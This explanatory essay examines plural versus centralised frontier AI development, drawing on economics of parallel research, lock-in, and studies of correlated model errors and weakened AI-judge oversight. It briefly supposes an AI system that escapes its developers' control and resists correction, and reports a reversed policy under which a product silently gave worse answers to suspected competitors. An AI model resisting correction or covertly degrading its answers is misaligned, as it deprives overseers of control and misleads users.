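# Competition and centralised control in AI development: the case for many developers and its risks for safety

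## What do competition and centralised control mean in AI development, and where do things stand?

People in AI governance have long disagreed about how many organisations should build the most advanced AI and who should have authority over them. Some researchers and executives favour several independent companies, arguing that rivals try different methods, catch one another's errors and keep any one of them from gaining unchecked power. Others expect rivals under pressure to cut corners on safety, and would put the work under a single authority or at least under common limits. The dispute is older than most of today's AI companies, and two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, were founded partly because of it.

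Today's advanced AI systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and other data. Their developers then train them further to converse, write software and carry out long tasks. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The largest models have trillions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Training and running models both require compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres.

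A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability available. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Much of the argument about who should build AI concerns AGI and whatever comes after it, because such a system could do the work of scientists, soldiers and officials, and could help build its own successor. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Competition matters to alignment because the work takes staff, compute and time that a developer could otherwise spend on a more capable model.

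Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster, and to spend less on safety, for fear of being overtaken. Rivalry can also improve safety through a race to the top, in which companies copy each other's safer practices to win staff, customers or trust. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works at Anthropic, the company he runs. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice had persuaded them to join. Worries about control include power concentration, in which a small group gains decisive political, military or economic power through AI, and lock-in, in which an early choice of method, values or ruler becomes very hard to reverse.

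### Developers, approaches and deciders

People who call for more competition or more control may mean any of three numbers, which can change independently: how many organisations develop frontier AI, how many distinct research approaches they pursue in total, and how many parties have a say in what they train and release.

Ten companies that train the same kind of network on much the same data are pursuing something close to a single approach. Such a field is prone to homogenisation, in which different AI systems give the same answers and make the same mistakes. Conversely, a single organisation can pursue several approaches. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, tried several ways of producing bomb fuel at once under one command.

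The number of people or institutions making decisions about AI development can change even when the number of companies doesn't. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The number of developers stayed the same, but the government took over part of the company's decision about release. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) sketches a company that would be the only AGI developer but have owners all over the world. Foreign governments could buy shares up to a cap, perhaps 20% for any one country. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises another mixed case, in which one project trains the models and many companies adapt them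 and compete to sell access.

Plural development means that several independent developers build AI and none of them can decide for the others. Centralised control means that one body decides what advanced AI anyone trains and releases, whether or not it builds any itself. Coordinated development means that separate developers keep competing but accept common limits or safety rules.

Arguments that rest on the number of approaches, developers or deciders are often applied to one of the other two. The claim that competition finds better methods depends on the number of approaches. Racing depends mainly on the number of developers, and protection against tyranny depends on the number of deciders. A merger of two companies with near-identical methods would barely reduce the variety of research. A law that required one agency to approve every release would leave the number of companies unchanged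 but reduce the number of final deciders to one.

### Five arrangements, from least to most centralised

The least centralised arrangement is open-weight release to all, in which a developer publishes a model's trained weights and anyone can download, run and modify it. For example, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced a three-trillion-parameter model in late October and promised to release the weights on 4 November. Until the release, Moonshot could withdraw the model or refuse a customer, but it could do neither for copies people had already downloaded. Open release spreads control over use much further than control over training, because few organisations can afford to train such a model. Even running a model of that size requires data-centre hardware.

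Rival closed companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. Each company can monitor how customers use its own model, block some requests and withdraw the product, but it can't control a competitor's model in these ways. Therefore, as Bostrom points out, if one company forgoes a profitable product because it looks harmful to society, another may offer it instead.

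Common rules, whether set by statute, industry agreement or treaty, would bind those same rivals without merging them. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, who could check that the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek similar terms with authoritarian states. Amodei concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult for competitors and would need government support.

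A single national project would replace a country's competing AI developers with one. Its advocates usually take the Manhattan Project as the model, and the version that Forethought analyses would pool Western compute and tie the project closely to the US government. Nationalisation is only one way to create such a project. In Bostrom's single-company variant, the government subsidises one private firm, hinders its competitors and waives antitrust law so that the firm can buy them. Other countries could still run their own projects, and Bostrom describes the American proposal as a contest with a similar Chinese effort. There might then be two developers worldwide.

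A single international project would centralise AI development the most. Proposals for such a project are named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together, and Intelsat, a consortium begun in 1964 through which countries jointly owned communications satellites. According to Bostrom, no international body runs a frontier AI project, and no national government is publicly known to run one.

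This order follows the number of places where development happens, and is a less reliable guide to who makes the decisions. For example, a regulator that could veto every training run would have centralised control no matter how many companies there were, and an international project with dozens of voting members could spread decisions more widely than a national one.

### Where the question came from

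Bostrom gave the question its modern form in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about what happens once machines far exceed human intelligence. The book contrasts a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, with a "multipolar" outcome in which several powers hold comparable systems. Which outcome occurs depends largely on how far the leading project is ahead of the next and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader may gain an advantage that no one can contest, but if it takes decades, others have time to catch up. This is largely why it matters to the debate how many months separate today's companies.

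OpenAI and Anthropic each began as a corrective to an existing leader, and each added a competitor to the field. Google bought DeepMind, then the most prominent laboratory with AGI as its goal, in January 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit that intended to share its research freely. OpenAI later added a for-profit arm and stopped publishing the weights of its leading models. In 2021 a group of its former staff, including Amodei, founded Anthropic to show that a company could build AI more carefully and still succeed.

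By 2024 there were also proposals to centralise AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted and defended a large American government project, and the idea drew enough interest for Forethought to examine what would change if several Western projects became one. Its researchers focused on racing, power concentration and the security of model weights against theft. They found it very unclear whether centralising would be better overall, but tentatively leaned against it.

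### The field at the end of 2026

Three American companies lead AI development. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many standard tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both had 166. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

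Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the three-point gap between Google and the October leaders equals less than three months of progress, and Anthropic's five-point lead in November equals a little over four. But Epoch's 90% intervals for several earlier leading models are three to five points wide, so the October gap may be mostly noise. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has an interest here, since the estimate served to show how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying training for six weeks, but it fits the index.

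How far other models trail the leaders depends on how the gap is measured. Chinese models and open-weight models overlap heavily, because the strongest open-weight models now come from China, though Amazon publishes weights as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in days, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open model arrives. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, as Barry found for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

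| Who trails the closed or US frontier | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best US open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model on cyber tasks (GLM-5.3) | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
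| Chinese models | General ability, average from 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |

On some measures, the followers look even closer. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the Moonshot model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index at its October debut, above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53, and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. A gap that small is compatible with a lag of months, because the top scores are close together. Test scores may also overstate the followers' abilities. Mantell and Stewart reported that when Epoch tried six models on 11 tasks from its own office work, shortly before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.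 Every lag in the table is measured from a public release, and Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* puts Google's share of all AI compute sold since 2022 at about a quarter. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and Anthropic rely almost entirely on these five companies for compute. Some of the five also own large but non-controlling stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes as hedges on their own AI work. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic, supplies it with chips and owns part of it. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the compute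 delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The sums involved keep most newcomers out. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, put Google's share of those commitments at $811 billion. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier training, so chip ownership overstates the five companies' control over that training. Their control may also be weakening, because the AI laboratories are becoming large-scale data-centre operators themselves, according to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026).

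AI development is multipolar by the distinction Bostrom drew in 2014. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cannot make decisions for one another, and Meta, Amazon, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi all develop their own models. The field is also small. Three companies made all five top-scoring models on Epoch's October list. Every developer named here is American or Chinese, so two governments together have legal authority over all of them.

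## Why might many independent developers find better and safer methods?

The idea that many independent developers will find better methods than one comes from economics. Its main papers, written decades before modern AI, make three claims. First, no planner can gather all the knowledge that good decisions require. Second, when nobody knows which method will work, trying several at once tends to work better than choosing one early. Third, an early choice can shut out better alternatives once many people have built on it. Writers who apply these claims to AI add that safety also depends on people finding and correcting mistakes.

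### Knowledge that no planner holds

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that every economy involves planning, because somebody has to decide how to use its resources. The dispute over central planning was therefore about who should plan. Under central planning one authority decides for everyone, whereas competition means "decentralized planning by many separate persons". Hayek held that the better system is the one that makes fuller use of what people know.

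Much of what people know is about particular circumstances rather than general rules. Hayek's examples include a machine that stands idle, a person whose skill is going to waste and a cargo ship with empty space. A central board could receive such facts only as statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that may matter. The facts also change from day to day. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must make the decisions, learning from prices what they need to know about everyone else. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and its users economise, though most of them never learn why.

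An AI developer's staff have plenty of knowledge like this. They know which training run behaved oddly last week, and which colleague can tell a real problem from a false alarm. But Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to draw on all the scientific knowledge available, although someone still has to choose the experts. This matters here because knowledge of how to train a network, or how to detect that it is deceiving its users, is largely scientific.

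Prices also do little to spread knowledge about safety. If a company discovers that a training method makes models deceptive, no price rises as a result, so its rivals will learn of it only if the company tells them or they discover it themselves. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger for decisions about how hospitals or factories should use AI than for the decision about how many organisations should train it.

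### Parallel search under uncertainty

In the 1950s economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, studied how many competing designs the Air Force should pay for. One of them, Richard Nelson, published the best-known analysis in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft.

Nobody can tell whether a design is good or poor until they build and fly a prototype, which takes $10 million and 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one and a poor one if it doesn't.

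| Plan | Chance of finding a good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 40% | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | 64% | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | 78% | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, because it makes an expensive rescue of a poor design less likely. If each month of delay cost the Air Force $1 million, as Nelson assumed, the best plan is to build three prototypes at once. He concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

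Scherer pointed out that Nelson had compared only plans for building all the prototypes at once. Building them one after another, and stopping at the first good design, is the cheapest plan in the table but the slowest. On these figures, it is better than the simultaneous plans only if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000. The value of parallel search in AI therefore depends partly on whether speed is worth the extra money, and people who favour pacing think it often isn't.

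If each of n approaches works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one works is 1−(1−p)^n. With p = 0.3, this chance is 0.30 for one approach, 0.51 for two and 0.76 for four. If each approach has only a 5% chance of working, it takes 59 of them to reach a 95% chance that at least one works.

The 0.76 figure assumes that the four approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that they all succeed or fail together because they rest on the same assumption. In that case, they are no better than a single approach. The overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.76, or about 0.53, which is barely more than two independent approaches would give. Adding a fifth approach tied to the others in the same way would raise the figure to 0.57, while adding a fully independent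 one would raise it to 0.67. A count of companies can therefore be misleading, though how similar today's models are has to be measured.

In an earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson argued that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. AI safety research clearly meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what counts as a prototype. Experiments on small models are cheap, but the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Nelson's reasoning therefore supports running many small experiments more clearly than having many frontier developers.

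### How an early choice shuts out better ones

Parallel search helps only if the alternatives survive long enough for someone to compare them. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur used a model to explain how they can disappear too soon. He published the much-cited version in 1989.

It applies to technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more people adopt them. This can happen because experience with a technology leads to better versions, or because users benefit from compatibility. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same gauge.

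In Arthur's model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology is worth more to them at the time. Suppose that half of them value technology A at 10 points and technology B at 5, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 5. Each earlier adoption adds 2 points to a technology's value for everybody. At first everyone follows their own preference, so the lead shifts by chance. But once A is three adoptions ahead, its lead is worth 6 points, which outweighs the 5-point preference of the people who would otherwise choose B, and everyone chooses A from then on. With these numbers, one technology takes over after nine choices on average, and either is equally likely to win. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later restatement, describes the lead as a random walk between two limits, beyond which the technology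 that is behind can't recover.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose all adopters have the same taste. A starts at 10 points and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 and gains 2. The first adopter picks A because it is worth more, which raises A to 11, and everyone after does the same. After 20 adoptions A is worth 30 points, but B would have been worth 48 if people had chosen it. A subsidy of little more than 2 points to the first couple of adopters would have put B ahead. By the twentieth adoption it would take more than 22. Arthur therefore expected small subsidies to do nothing for a technology that had already lost, and large ones to drive out the winner rather than restore a balance.

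Cars may be a real case of a worse technology winning because of an early lead. Arthur suggested that petrol engines gained their decisive lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. He cited engineering studies suggesting that steam might have been preferable if it had been developed as intensively, though he urged caution about such claims.

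AI development has some of the features that produce increasing returns. Chips, software and staff skills built around one kind of network make that kind cheaper to improve, and rival approaches have to compete without them. Arthur's model describes lock-in to a technology, which is different from the lock-in of values or rulers.

In Arthur's model, lock-in comes from the free choices of independent adopters, with no planner involved. Arthur warned that leaving such a market alone does not guarantee that the fittest technology will survive. In simulations from the economist Robin Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, stronger learning effects appeared to bring lock-in sooner and to raise the chance that an inferior technology would win. A company that gets ahead, partly by chance, can also go on to dominate a market. The Santa Fe Institute's profile of Arthur, *W. Brian Arthur*, gives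 Google's victory over Yahoo and AltaVista as an example. A field with many AI developers might therefore end up with only one, without anybody deciding that it should. However, Arthur found that competing technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

### The light-water reactor

Nuclear power is the standard historical case of lock-in, largely because of a 1990 study by Cowan. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs used heavy water, gas or liquid sodium. Cowan argued that light water dominated mainly because the US Navy had developed it early for submarines. It had a long head start when a market for civilian power appeared, and it was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* accepts this account, and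 adds that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate.

*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Energy Department, gives light water more credit. It describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of nuclear research, paid for experimental and demonstration reactors of several kinds. Light-water reactors proved the most economical and reliable. After the alternatives failed in a second round of demonstration plants, the agency put most of its effort into light water. By this account, a central authority tested several kinds of reactor in parallel and picked the one that had performed best.

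These two histories can be reconciled. A design with years of naval engineering behind it would be expected to do well in demonstrations, even if another design had more potential. As Arthur observed, when technologies improve with use, which one is better depends on how much people have used each. The demonstrations could show which reactor was best at the time, but not which would have been best after equal development.

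The commercial orders that followed weaken the case for competition more. American utilities ordered all of the country's commercial reactors between 1963 and 1975. The earliest were not finished until 1968 and 1969, and utilities had already ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity by the time the first full-scale plants were running. They knew almost nothing about real costs and consistently underestimated them. General Electric and Westinghouse had encouraged them with fixed-price offers, and lost heavily on the 14 plants they sold that way. Four large manufacturers competed for the business, but Gillespie and colleagues found that competition did not sort the better designs from the worse, most likely because the cost figures arrived too late. By then the agency had already narrowed the field to light water, so the manufacturers were in effect all pursuing one approach.

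### The argument applied to AI

Jeremy Howard (2023), co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early and forceful case for wide participation in AI in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to proposals that governments should set standards for frontier models and license their developers. He objected that a licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, leaving a few companies with full access and everyone else with a restricted service. This, he argued, would reduce competition and create a single point of failure. Wider access would let people with many kinds of expertise look for and counter threats, as he thought had already happened in cybersecurity. He preferred to regulate risky uses and let the rules change as people learned more.

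Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a related argument in a 2025 essay. She borrowed the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, in which people try things, compete and learn from the results, and stasis, in which somebody tries to steer the future towards a known outcome. Toner takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but she worried that many popular ways of reducing them, such as keeping the technology in a few hands, tend towards stasis. She called for safety ideas that preserve experiment and criticism.

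Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, made a version of this argument in 2026. He writes that "Safety is error correction", and argues that medicine, aviation and engineering advanced because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and he does not want openness regardless of the risks. He proposes a research commons, a shared institution with enough compute, money and staff for independent scientists to work at the frontier. It would have less money than the largest companies, but he thinks this could push it towards designs and alignment methods they overlook.

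He also describes a policy at Anthropic under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Objections from researchers with no authority over Anthropic led it to reverse the policy, which supports his point about outside criticism. The episode also shows how a developer can obstruct the people best placed to check its work or compete with it.

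Howard and Konwinski argue mostly by analogy with other fields, and neither offers data showing that more AI developers have found more errors. Much of what they want is also access for outsiders rather than more developers. One company that opened its models to thousands of independent researchers would satisfy a good part of Howard's argument, which ten secretive companies would not. Howard also assumed that an organisation could join the frontier for about $100 million, which even the smallest companies on a list of the world's 2,000 largest could afford, but the cost has since risen to the billions that Konwinski cites, which far fewer can afford.

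### Could one organisation search just as well?

The simplest reply to the argument from parallel search is that one organisation can run several teams. In Nelson's own example, a single customer, the Air Force, paid for competing prototypes. Companies do this too. Scherer reports that DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and took five of them further.

The Manhattan Project pursued several methods at once on a very large scale. In 1942 the US authorities were backing five ways of producing the material for an atomic bomb, and expected each to cost about $100 million. They took four into production. They also developed two bomb designs and used both.

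But the same history shows that one set of managers can misjudge a method's promise. The ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it as a gas, was among the favourites, but it proved intractable, and in November 1942 the authorities cancelled the plant that was to use it. Poorer countries that wanted enriched uranium later preferred the centrifuge. Cancelling the plant may well have been right for a project in a hurry, but it shows how quickly a central decision can end work on a method.

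Scherer points out that an organisation running many trials may favour certain broad approaches in all of them, so that its trials tend to succeed or fail together. It then gets much less than the full benefit that the formula gives for that many trials. Independent developers protect against this because no manager can cancel a project at another company, and researchers who disagree with their managers can take their ideas elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders did. A single project could imitate some of this by giving its teams separate budgets and leaders who can't overrule one another, but it would still need a director willing to keep funding methods they think are wrong.

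### Duplication and secrecy

Independent developers also repeat one another's work. Pankaj Tandon, in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, allowed that some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but found that competing firms may duplicate too much. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, observes that many of the possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge. Companies that read the same papers and hire from the same universities are therefore likely to try the same things.

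Scherer's "dartboard experiment" illustrates how much research would overlap by chance alone. The board has 100 cells, most with small payoffs and a few with very large ones. Researchers throw at random because they can't tell in advance which cells are valuable. Out of 100 throws, about 36 add nothing because they hit a cell that an earlier throw had already hit. When throws are cheap, making that many is still worthwhile because a few cells hold so much of the total value. Overlap on this scale therefore doesn't prove waste, but it does become expensive when each throw costs as much as a frontier training run.

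Competing companies could put too many teams on the same profitable capability and too few on safety. Scherer notes that when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, companies run fewer parallel projects than would be best for society, though a race to be first can narrow the gap. An alignment method that works would protect everyone, including the customers of rival companies, but its inventor would collect only part of that value.

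Secrecy changes the odds much more than duplication does. The 0.76 figure for four approaches is the chance that at least one works, which is the right measure if the other developers then adopt it. Suppose instead that all four need a working alignment method, each has a 30% chance of finding one, and none of them share. The chance that all four succeed is 0.3^4, or less than 1%. A single developer with the same odds would have a 30% chance of making everything it released safe. On these assumptions, four independent developers are far better than one if they share what they learn about safety, and far worse if they don't. Real companies fall between these extremes, since they publish some safety research and hire each other's staff.

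### Errors that nobody can correct

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can act on them. In aviation, one of Konwinski's examples, investigators can study a crash and make other aircraft safer. Similarly, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, regulators imposed new safety rules on reactors under construction and on those already running. Utilities had already committed themselves to one kind of reactor, but regulators could still apply what they learned from the accident.

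If an AI system escaped its developers' control and resisted correction, people might not get the chance to learn from the failure. Howard argues that we won't truly understand the effects of advanced AI until we create it, and that governments therefore shouldn't hurry to regulate. People who fear an irreversible failure draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, because they don't expect a second attempt. Howard also argues that developing a model can't itself cause harm, because a model does damage only when somebody uses it. That premise is hard to defend for a system that can act on other computers while its developers are still training or testing it.

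The strength of this objection to having many developers depends on when dangerous faults first become visible. Dozens of independent teams can look for faults that appear in small, cheap models before anyone trains a large one, which is close to the situation Nelson had in mind. But if the faults appear only in the most capable systems, each additional frontier developer builds another system that might be too dangerous to build at all.

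## Do many developers in fact produce diverse AI systems?

Some researchers measure how much AI developers differ by comparing the answers their finished models give, which outsiders can collect without a company's help. Others compare the topics on which AI researchers publish. Both measures are indirect. For example, two companies could arrive at similar answers by different methods.

### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

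Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a hidden fault will affect all of them at once, as a single disease can destroy a region planted with one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can cause harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. The two teams of recruiters make independent mistakes, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

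Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, the recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

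| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm hires better people by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 6.19 instead of the 6.21 it would have had if both had used separate recruiters. Separate recruiters do better because one team may spot a good candidate whom the other has overlooked, whereas both firms reject a candidate whom the shared algorithm wrongly ranks last. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% with separate recruiters.

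The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, which has three firms, the average falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another, the loss is about 4%. Under another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

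For AI developers, the shared tool might be a training method or a test for dangerous behaviour. Each developer could sensibly adopt the best test available, and they would then all miss the same faults. How much harm this would do depends on how similar the developers' systems already are.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

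Random guessing is a weak baseline because people and models both choose some wrong answers more often than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about how alike models are can change drastically with the baseline and with the choice of models and questions. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. In the larger set, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture, or basic network design, raised it by about 8, from a base of about 40%. Most of the agreement therefore did not come from a shared developer or architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors.

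Models from different companies may also share an origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of that gap would exist even if the models made no mistakes, because firms with perfect judgement would all reject the same weak applicants.

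Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for how often two models would agree by chance, given their accuracy. They compared each model with models of similar ability from other developers and found that mistakes overlapped more among the more capable models. Harder questions explained little of this increase.

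They then had nine models grade other models' written answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from a Llama model, made by Meta, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%.

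AI models from different developers appear to make much more similar forecasting errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

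Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to convert such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth k / (1 + (k−1)r) independent ones. By this formula, the three AI forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, whereas three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, and found a correlation of 0.39. That makes them worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. However, Kohli counted any departure from the majority view of 100 people as an error, and people often disagreed about these sentences.

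Choosing models from different developers helps a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models by reading their internal states to see which statements they treated as true. With one method of reading those states, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was almost the same, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. This share depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on whether they are wrong together, so choosing a more accurate model may help more than choosing a less closely related one.

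### Answers to open questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested models on open-ended requests, which leave more room for legitimate variety than exam questions with one right answer. They put 100 requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how close these lists were. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the most common answer was that time is a river.

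Jiang and colleagues compared a score of 0.8 with scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using the original data, they found that answers expressing quite different ideas still scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest scores between models. But the original pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained.

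Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models' answers should be compared with human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

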